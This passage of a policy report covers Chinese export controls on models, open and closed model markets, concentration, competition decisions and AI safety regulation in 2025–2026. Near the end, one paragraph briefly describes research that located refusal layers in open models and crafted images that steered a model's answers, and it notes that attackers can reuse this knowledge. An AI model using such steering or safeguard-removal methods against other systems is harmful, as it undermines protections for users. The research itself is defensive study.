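The controls cover transfers of ownership or control to foreigners, licences to use the technology abroad, and the installation of unpublished restricted models on computers overseas. They do not cover access through APIs, websites, apps or online software services. They also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The next table shows how 荣 applies these rules to four models.

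| Model | Threshold it meets | Weights | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | over 2 trillion parameters | published | no |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | over 2 trillion parameters | open version published | not the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | among the world's ten best | published | no |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | over 2 trillion parameters | closed | yes |

Baidu could still sell foreigners access to ERNIE 5.0 through an API, but it would need permission to install the model on a foreign customer's machines. The draft therefore gives Chinese companies another reason to publish their largest models.

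The rules are less clear for a company that wants to publish a new model above a threshold, because the exemption covers technology that is already public. The commerce ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some releases would need a licence. If so, the government could delay or block the release of a leading model.

Smaller models are well below the first two thresholds. ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses 14 billion parameters for each token, and Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its pretraining took 6 × 14 billion × 33.5 trillion = 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirty-fifth of the limit. Even Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which had the highest known training compute of any Chinese model in 2025, used about 15 per cent of the limit.

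Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the ministries published it.

### Chip makers and American open models

Nvidia and AMD have a financial reason to publish models, since they profit when people run almost any model on their chips. They publish more open models than any other American organizations, and many of their uploads are existing models adapted to their own chips, which is strong evidence that the releases are meant to help sell hardware. Nvidia also trains its own models, such as Nemotron 3 Super.

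Nvidia researchers argue, in a paper Luong cites, that small specialised models can do most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of leading models. If many more businesses run their own models, Nvidia gains customers beyond the few companies that now buy most of its chips. But cheaper models could reduce the number of chips each task needs, so the effect on Nvidia's sales is uncertain.

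The chip makers' uploads make the American share of open releases look larger than its share of training. Most of the large American open models in Hugging Face's summer report were derivatives of Chinese ones. American companies that do not publish models also rely on Chinese ones. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has guessed that 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but Luong calls this a rough estimate and cites no survey for it.

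Large American open models have become more competitive since the summer. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, the start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam, the same week, and by 3 December Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model. Lambert, who campaigns for American open models, estimates that Muse Spark Open and Beam roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Lambert also says that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality. If so, an American company may benefit from publishing its own model without matching the best Chinese one.

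## Market concentration and competition

Roughly ten companies can build language models close to the best available, but two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, receive more than half of the world's spending on generative AI. Almost all of the ten depend on the same few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. A market with many capable developers can still be concentrated, either in its sales or in the supply of what developers need.

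### How many companies can train a frontier model

The number of companies counted as leading developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still qualify. In early December 2026, Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the closed leaders and Amazon's was about six months behind. A six-month limit would probably include about ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon. A limit of a few weeks might include only three or four.

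Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 43 language model developers at the start of 2025 and 85 by early December, mostly using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Most of the newcomers published their weights, while the number of developers with closed models hardly changed. Some of the newcomers' models are adaptations of other developers' work. Three of the paper's four authors have posts at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

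### How sales are divided

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $1 billion at the start of 2025. You and Bye cite an estimate from the research firm Exponential View that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. On these figures, Anthropic has about a third of the market and OpenAI about a fifth.

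Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Annualised revenue extrapolates from about a month of sales. Anthropic's recorded revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, which would be $68 billion over a year.

Surveys of business customers disagree about who leads. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56 per cent. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 per cent and Google's at 21 per cent, according to a newsletter by kcalhoon. Both firms are venture investors, and each has invested in the company it found to be ahead.

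The cloud company Vercel sells a gateway that, like OpenRouter, routes requests to many developers' models, so its records measure spending without relying on what people report. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Anthropic received 65 per cent of the money spent through the gateway in July 2026, and the four largest closed developers together received 89 per cent.

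| Source | What it measures | Leader's share | The source's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and Bye | revenue from all generative AI, mid-2026 | Anthropic, about 33% | researchers at Epoch AI, no direct stake |
| a16z | large companies' spending | OpenAI, about 56% | invests in OpenAI |
| Menlo Ventures | business spending | Anthropic, 40% | invests in Anthropic |
| Vercel | spending through its gateway, July 2026 | Anthropic, 65% | sells the gateway |

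Anthropic received 65 per cent of spending on Vercel's gateway, which alone contributes 0.65² = 0.42 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18. By tokens, the shares were 30 per cent for Anthropic, about 25 for DeepSeek, 13 for OpenAI and 11 for Google, which together give an index of about 0.18. Use on the gateway is much less concentrated than spending. But the gateway serves software developers and leaves out subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT, so neither measure covers the whole market.

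### Who controls what the developers need

Most of the world's AI computing capacity belongs to five American companies, and most of it runs on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. Anthropic's stock market filing indicates what it costs a developer to depend on these suppliers. The company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing, EconoTimes reports. That is about 11 times its annualised revenue. It owes $70.7 billion within a year, and some contracts require payment even for capacity it does not use. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

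Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Two of them, Google and Amazon, build rival models and are major investors in the company. Google reportedly owns about 14 per cent of it, according to the industry website The State of AI, and Amazon has committed billions. SpaceX, which owns xAI, supplies Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites SpaceX's prospectus.

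An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller laboratory because it has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. This gives Anthropic bargaining power that a new developer with little revenue lacks, since a supplier that raised its prices sharply could lose one of its largest customers.

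### Where the 80 and 95 per cent figures come from

Longpre and colleagues cite a finding that closed models account for 80 per cent of use and 95 per cent of revenue. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports matching figures, based on daily data from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open models processed 20.67 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter and earned 4.18 per cent of revenue. These averages cover one platform with just under 1 per cent of the market for model access, and they exclude subscription chatbots and models that people run on their own computers.

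Nagle and Yue estimated payments, which they did not observe, by multiplying each model's tokens by its price. Where several companies offered the same model, they used the lowest price. For the week of 14 September 2025, their estimates were $2.7 million for Anthropic, $831,000 for Google, $359,000 for OpenAI and $76,000 for DeepSeek, the leading open developer.

The gap between tokens and revenue is mostly a matter of price. If open models have a share s of tokens and cost r times as much as closed ones, then:

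open share of revenue = s × r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

Nagle and Yue found that open models cost 15.66 per cent as much as closed ones. With s = 0.2067 and r = 0.1566, the formula gives 3.9 per cent, close to the 4.18 per cent they report. The difference probably arises because they compare only input-token prices.

Mozilla's 2026 report is the usual source for a very similar pair of numbers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites it for the figures that open models have 20 per cent of use, measured in tokens, and 4 per cent of revenue. Mozilla's own announcement, however, gives "roughly a third" of use and 4 per cent of revenue. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* (2026) notes that Mozilla used OpenRouter data and cited Nagle and Yue, so the 4 per cent probably comes from them. If so, both pairs of figures repeat the same finding, and the version with a third of use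 combines numbers from different periods.

Open-weight models have since gained a much larger share of use. In mid-2026 they accounted for 69.1 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter, according to the venture investor Tunguz. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that their share on Vercel's gateway rose from 11 per cent in April to 36 per cent in July, and reached 62 per cent on 22 August.

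Revenue has shifted less towards open models, which received 8.6 per cent of Vercel spending in July, up from under 4 per cent in June. Almost all of the increase went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vercel counts only four open-weight developers serving their own models, which excludes Qwen, among others, and it values every request at list price.

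Both platforms attract people who want to compare models and switch between them. A bank that contracts directly with OpenAI would not appear on either platform. The 69 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that open models have become popular with this group, but it probably overstates open models' share of all business use.

### Why customers pay more for closed models

Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Moving all of this use to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent. They applied the typical saving to an estimated market of $35.1 billion and estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. Other methods gave estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

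The calculation treats a model as a better choice if it is cheaper and has higher test scores, but customers also care about reliability, security and the cost of rewriting software. The $24.8 billion is best read as an estimate of how much customers would have to value everything other than price and test scores for their choices to make sense. The market estimate comes from Menlo Ventures. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

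Some of the reasons open models aren't used more widely are practical. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models, but only 51 per cent had put one into a working product, while 63 per cent had done so with a closed model. The gap was widest at big companies, where the rates were 57 and 73 per cent, according to UC Today. Developers who gave up on open models mostly blamed maintenance and the difficulty of connecting them to other systems. In Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle accepts that switching can be costly in the short run, but considers fears about performance and data privacy largely mistaken.

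### Why there might be only a few suppliers

The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, which means that one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than two. Their reasoning starts from the cost of training. If a developer spends a fixed amount F and then c on each of n customers, then:

average cost = F ÷ n + c

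Suppose training a model costs a company $5 billion a year, regardless of how many customers it has, and serving each customer costs another $60. A single company with 100 million customers has an average cost of $110 per customer. If two companies each train a model and split those customers equally, their average cost is $160. If the split is unequal, the larger company has the lower average cost, so it can charge less and win more customers. The same investment can also support products in law, medicine and programming, which adds economies of scope.

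Other advantages may add to this one. A popular product brings in data about what users want, and a rich company can outbid others for researchers and text. Cloud companies can favour the developers they own shares in, or bundle a model with software that customers already use. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra describe competition among the leaders as fierce but warn that one of them could still come to dominate the market. They also worry about companies that control several stages of production, from chips to finished applications.

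AI that helps build its successors could further strengthen the leading company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, finds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this kind of self-improvement. If every leading company believes the same, each has a reason to spend as much as it can on research.

### How well the theory fits 2025 and 2026

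The assumption that each extra user costs little looks weak. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 per cent of its revenue on computing for customers, and AI agents use more computing than chatbots do. A growing market also spreads the fixed cost over more customers. If the example above had a billion customers instead of 100 million, the average cost per customer would be $65 with one company and only slightly higher, $70, with two companies splitting the market. But the fixed cost is growing quickly too, as training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year.

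The leading model developers have changed often. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and that none of the ten most popular models at the end of the year had existed ten months earlier. On Vercel's gateway, Google fell from nearly 40 per cent of tokens in April 2026 to 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek rose from under 1 per cent to a quarter. Leading developers of open models can also lose their position. Meta had 37.4 per cent of tokens among OpenRouter's ten most used open models in January 2025 and none a year later, according to Lambert and Brand.

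On GPQA, a test of postgraduate science questions, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks a year later, according to Nagle and Yue. Products are harder to match than test scores, however. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment research note, estimates that benchmark leads lose half their value in 6 to 12 months, but that customers who have built Anthropic's coding tool into their systems are much slower to leave.

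Prices for a given level of ability have fallen sharply. According to Mozilla, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a sixtieth of its earlier level over the 45 months to 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. It also reports a 600-fold fall between 2020 and 2026. Halving every 1.10 years would produce only a 44-fold fall in six years, so the larger figure probably also reflects a move to cheaper kinds of model.

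Customers who want the best model have gained less from this. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's tokens cost 3.4 times as much as everyone else's in June 2026 and 4.4 times as much in July. The average price of a token fell by 13.6 per cent in July, but it would have barely changed if customers had not moved to cheaper models. Prices at the bottom of the market can rise too. In August DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level, according to Mozilla.

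The evidence on how readily customers switch models is mixed. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and three in five of the larger teams changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between June and July. But Demirer and colleagues, who also had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that in a typical month more than half of firms used a single model. Most firms that used several sent over 90 per cent of their requests to one. The Azure firms are probably more typical of large businesses, while Vercel's customers have chosen a service designed for switching.

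A lasting monopoly looks unlikely on this record, since a company that was far behind in early 2025 now leads in revenue, and a Chinese developer went from almost nothing to second place by volume in three months. The market is much better described as a small group of companies that compete hard but still take most of the money. Korinek and Vipra's concern about companies controlling several stages has held up better than the prediction of natural monopoly, because the largest cloud companies supply, invest in and compete with the leading developers.

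### What competition authorities found and did

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority was among the first competition regulators to study foundation models. In April 2024 it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It warned that companies that control chips, data or cloud computing could restrict rivals' access, that companies with popular products could steer customers to their own models, and that partnerships could strengthen both kinds of power.

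The CMA then examined five partnerships under merger law and blocked none.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | not a merger: Microsoft had too little influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | a merger, because Microsoft hired most of the staff, but no serious harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' joint market share were too small for a review |
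| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | not a merger: Google had too little influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | not a new merger: Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not gained control |

Four of the five decisions depended on whether the CMA had the power to review the deal, so they provide little evidence that the partnerships are harmless. A cloud company can invest billions and become a developer's main supplier without gaining the votes or board seats that regulators look for under merger law. In July 2025 the CMA finished a separate investigation of cloud computing. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the UK market and proposed considering both for special regulation.

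In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published the results a year later. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return they received shares in the developers, part of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to limit deals with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

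The FTC's staff warned that these terms could make it hard for a developer to change suppliers, make it hard for other companies to get computing power and engineers, and let the cloud companies learn confidential details about a developer whose models compete with their own. The study did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

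More recent cases have dealt with access to users. In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, as part of the remedy in an internet search case. Three months later, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend rules that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened an investigation of the same rules. These authorities could act faster because the companies already had dominant products, so nobody had to show that a model developer was dominant.

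### Does open release help the largest companies?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that open models do little to limit the power of the largest companies, contrary to what many people expect. They accept that open models offer some transparency and let outsiders reuse and extend them. But anyone who wants to train a competitor, or serve a model to millions of people, still needs computing power, data and labour that a few companies control.

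They also argue that openness can add to those companies' power. When developers build on Meta's models or its programming framework, PyTorch, Meta gets free improvements and a supply of workers it didn't pay to train. A cloud company earns money whenever customers run an open model on its machines. Large companies can also cite open releases when they lobby against regulation, suggesting that publishing weights has already made the market competitive.

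Several facts from 2025 and 2026 fit the argument. Alibaba's open models help sell its cloud services, and Nvidia's help sell its chips. Meta's move from Llama to Muse is a partial example of what FTC staff warned about in 2023, companies that start open and close later.

Other researchers give more weight to what people can do with a finished model. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere argued that open models distribute power and encourage innovation because many more people can decide how to adapt and use them. Nagle and Yue's data support this. They found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Companies selling the same model can compete only on price, speed and service, and customers can switch between them without changing models.

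DeepSeek is also a difficult case for Widder, Whittaker and West, because it had no large cloud business yet seems to have pushed Baidu and OpenAI into publishing model weights. The three could reply that DeepSeek still needed thousands of chips and a rich parent company, and that much of what users spend on running its models goes to data centre owners.

The two sides are partly talking about different stages. Open weights have increased competition among companies that run models and lowered prices for work that does not need the best model. So far they have had little effect on Anthropic's prices and have not reduced the market power of Nvidia or TSMC. Open weights will also keep limiting market power only if developers continue to pay for training and give the weights away, and Meta has already stopped releasing the weights of its best models.

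## Safety oversight and public accountability when builders are few

By mid-2025, 12 companies had trained all the publicly known models that probably exceeded the computing threshold for the European Union's strictest AI safety rules. This concentration may make oversight easier, because a regulator can keep track of 12 companies. In 2026, the US government took two leading closed models off the market with an order to just one company. But concentration may also let a few managers decide how much risk everyone else will bear and leave outsiders little to check. Regulators in both Europe and the US still depend mainly on developers for information about such models.

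### Which developers the rules cover

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total must be higher now. The count is also rough, because Epoch AI often had to infer a closed model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models may have passed the threshold.

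In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If so, a rule that covered a dozen companies in 2025 could soon cover many more.

The next table compares six models with the thresholds in European and American law, using compute estimates from the earlier sections.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | EU: general-purpose model (over 10²³) | EU: systemic risk (over 10²⁵) | California and New York: frontier model (over 10²⁶) |
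|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's Comma | 8.4 × 10²² | probably not | no | no |
| BigScience's BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | yes | no | no |
| Ai2's Olmo 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | yes | no | no |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | yes | no | no |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | no |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes | yes |

Under the assumptions used earlier for Olmo 3, renting enough chips for one training run costs about $140,000 at the lowest threshold, $14 million at the middle one and $140 million at the highest. Universities, institutes and open projects therefore fall outside the strictest rules mainly because they cannot afford to build the models those rules cover.

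### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's term for a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this normally means a model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

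The European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, such as helping people to make weapons or escaping human control. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, but it can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

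Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission has not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would keep the number of companies manageable, but it would also release developers such as Alibaba from the strictest duties before anyone had shown that their models were safe.

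The exemption for open models depends on the licence and not on the type of developer. A developer need not prepare the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative if it meets three conditions:

- The licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer does not charge for it.
- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public.
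- The model does not pose systemic risk.

The copyright policy and the training data summary remain compulsory. Apertus and Olmo 3 probably qualify for the exemption. BLOOM might not, because its licence forbids certain uses. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a university that offers its model for public download probably loses that protection.

People who modify a model rarely take on its developer's duties. They do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and even then they need to document only their own changes. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so someone who adapted the whole model would take on these duties only after training it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens, nearly as many as Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3.

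### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as large, and must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big company is classed as large.

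New York's RAISE Act now uses the same thresholds, after the amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, points out several remaining differences:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | already in force | from January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
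| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Universities | no exemption | exempt for academic research |
| Protection for whistleblowers | yes | no |

The New York exemption covers only accredited colleges and universities in the state and Empire AI, a research computing consortium, so Stanford would not qualify. The law's definition of a person includes associations and groups acting together, so a volunteer project could in principle count as a frontier developer. The definition covers only non-governmental bodies, so it probably excludes a state institute.

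These distinctions currently have little practical effect, because no university or volunteer project is known to have come close to 10²⁶ operations. New York's main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up or non-profit that trained a model at that scale would have legal duties but would not face those penalties for ignoring them.

Both laws count the computing power a developer has itself used, so a small company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model does not become a frontier developer.

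On Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have training compute estimates above 10²⁶ operations. Several other models on the list have no numerical estimate, and many more have come out since, so the number of companies covered is unclear. New York's new oversight office must publish a list of the large companies that have filed disclosures, which will eventually provide an official count.

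### What happened to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has relied on less formal methods. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary testing framework, under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order did not create a licensing requirement.

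On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal is good evidence that a government can act quickly against a closed model. Anthropic held the weights and controlled access, so officials had to deal with only one company. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped the company's service but not the copies on other people's computers.

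The forced withdrawal is weaker evidence that concentration makes AI safer, because a government can force a withdrawal for good or bad reasons and outsiders have no published standard by which to judge this one. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by September. In October, Conner still listed basic questions as unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American companies could face conflicting demands from the US and the EU, since the EU can also demand access to their models.

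The American review also appears to leave out open-weight models, a gap that the Japanese Cloud Watch column *オープンウエイトは審査対象外* (2026) calls strange. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed leaders. Delaying a closed model's release for much longer than that would therefore do little to keep its abilities from the public, unless governments could also prevent the release of comparable open-weight models.

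### How closely the EU can watch a few companies

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

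The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's estimated 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion would put its maximum fine at about $135 million, less than 1.5 per cent of what it spent that year. A €15 million fine would be far more serious for a small non-profit, so the maximum is not always proportional to a developer's resources. For a company like Anthropic, losing access to the European market would probably be a greater threat than the fine.

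*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. Some news reports at the time put the evaluation unit at 36. The safety team has about three people for each of the 12 companies on Epoch AI's list. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right and the team does not grow, each member would have roughly three to eight models to watch by the end of 2028. The Commission has asked for another 38 staff for the office, subject to the 2027 budget.

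Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the office should focus its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This is the best practical case for having few developers, but it holds only if those companies tell the office what it needs to know.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, found the regulator very cooperative before August.

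Published information has been slower to improve. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a preliminary assessment, found 39 of the training data summaries that the Act requires and judged that another 20 were missing. Most of those it assessed earned a C for transparency, and none named the websites that the developer had crawled. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it may not need a separate one if Sol is built on Luna. Many of the developers with poor summaries are among the richest companies in the world, so a lack of staff is unlikely to explain the problem.

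The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Having few developers to oversee helps a regulator much less when some of the most important ones are abroad and people can download their models without going through a European office.

### Who sets the standards and who checks them

California and New York require large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. A company decides which abilities it considers dangerous, what precautions each one requires and when a model is safe enough to release. It can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but those rules may be weak.

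Concentration makes this more of a problem. Both laws require developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice, but when only a handful of companies lead the industry, best practice is largely what those companies already do.

Earlier versions of both bills gave outsiders a stronger role. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. New York's bill also originally required third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must now describe how they use outside evaluators and how much those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. The laws set no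 minimum, so a company could presumably report that it used none.

The EU also relies partly on voluntary commitments. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta has not signed it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. For the parts they did not sign, these two companies must show compliance in some other way, which the AI Office has to assess separately.

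The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the Commission to a risky model. New York will pay for its oversight office with a compulsory charge on large developers. This is less worrying than voluntary funding because the companies cannot withhold the money, but the office will still need people who understand the models well enough to question the companies' assessments.

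Companies do most of the published testing of their new models, and they choose what to publish. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index found that nearly all leading developers report results on ability tests, but few report much on safety, fairness and similar matters. More governments have set up AI safety institutes. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 harmful incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its editors rely largely on English-language media, so better reporting may account for part of the rise.

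### What outside researchers can do with weights

An evaluator who can only send questions to a model learns how it answers them, but not why. The best evidence on what further access makes possible comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked at highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They reviewed 557 papers and found 258 that used the models in ways that required the weights. (Some papers appear under more than one family, so the number of different papers is 242.)

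The next table shows what researchers did with the weights. Many papers did more than one of these things.

| Use | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a task or subject | 67% |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Further pretraining | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

Miller and colleagues found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3. All of them used prompting, giving the model an input and studying its output. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned OpenAI's models through its API. The fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, offered only a few settings and did not let researchers see how the model's internals changed.

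Some research using model weights has direct value for safety. Researchers in Singapore found layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical for refusing harmful requests, and edited them to make the models harder to trick. Another team used its knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled the model's answers more than 80 per cent of the time. The drawback is that attackers can use the same knowledge.

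Miller and colleagues show convincingly that weights allow kinds of research that the APIs of the time did not. Their percentages do not measure how much research on open models needs weights, because they deliberately left out papers that only prompted the models. Most of the sample is also not about safety. Researchers often wanted to make a model cheaper to run or better at chemistry, medicine or Chinese.

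Nearly 90 per cent of the papers had authors at universities, about half had authors at companies, and 35 per cent had both. Universities publish more of their work than companies do, so the figures are a poor measure of how much safety research companies do in private.

Closed models can be hard to evaluate even by prompting. One team that wanted to test GPT-4's mathematical ability had access only through the chat website, so they could not tell exactly which version they were using or control how random its answers were. A developer can also retire a model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

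The models that outsiders can examine most closely have usually been the less capable ones. Most of the models in the Georgetown study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Today's best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier, but they are too large for many laboratories to run. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, which take up at least a terabyte even when compressed to 4 bits each. That is more than the combined memory of 12 Nvidia H100 chips. Many research groups have one machine with eight.

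### Who is responsible for a modified model

In *Open vs. Closed*, the civil liberties campaigner Stanley (2025) argues that openness matters more as fewer models dominate, because outsiders can find and correct a developer's choices. Users soon discovered that DeepSeek's models avoided subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search company Perplexity then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to remove the censorship, which nobody outside the developer could have done to a closed model.

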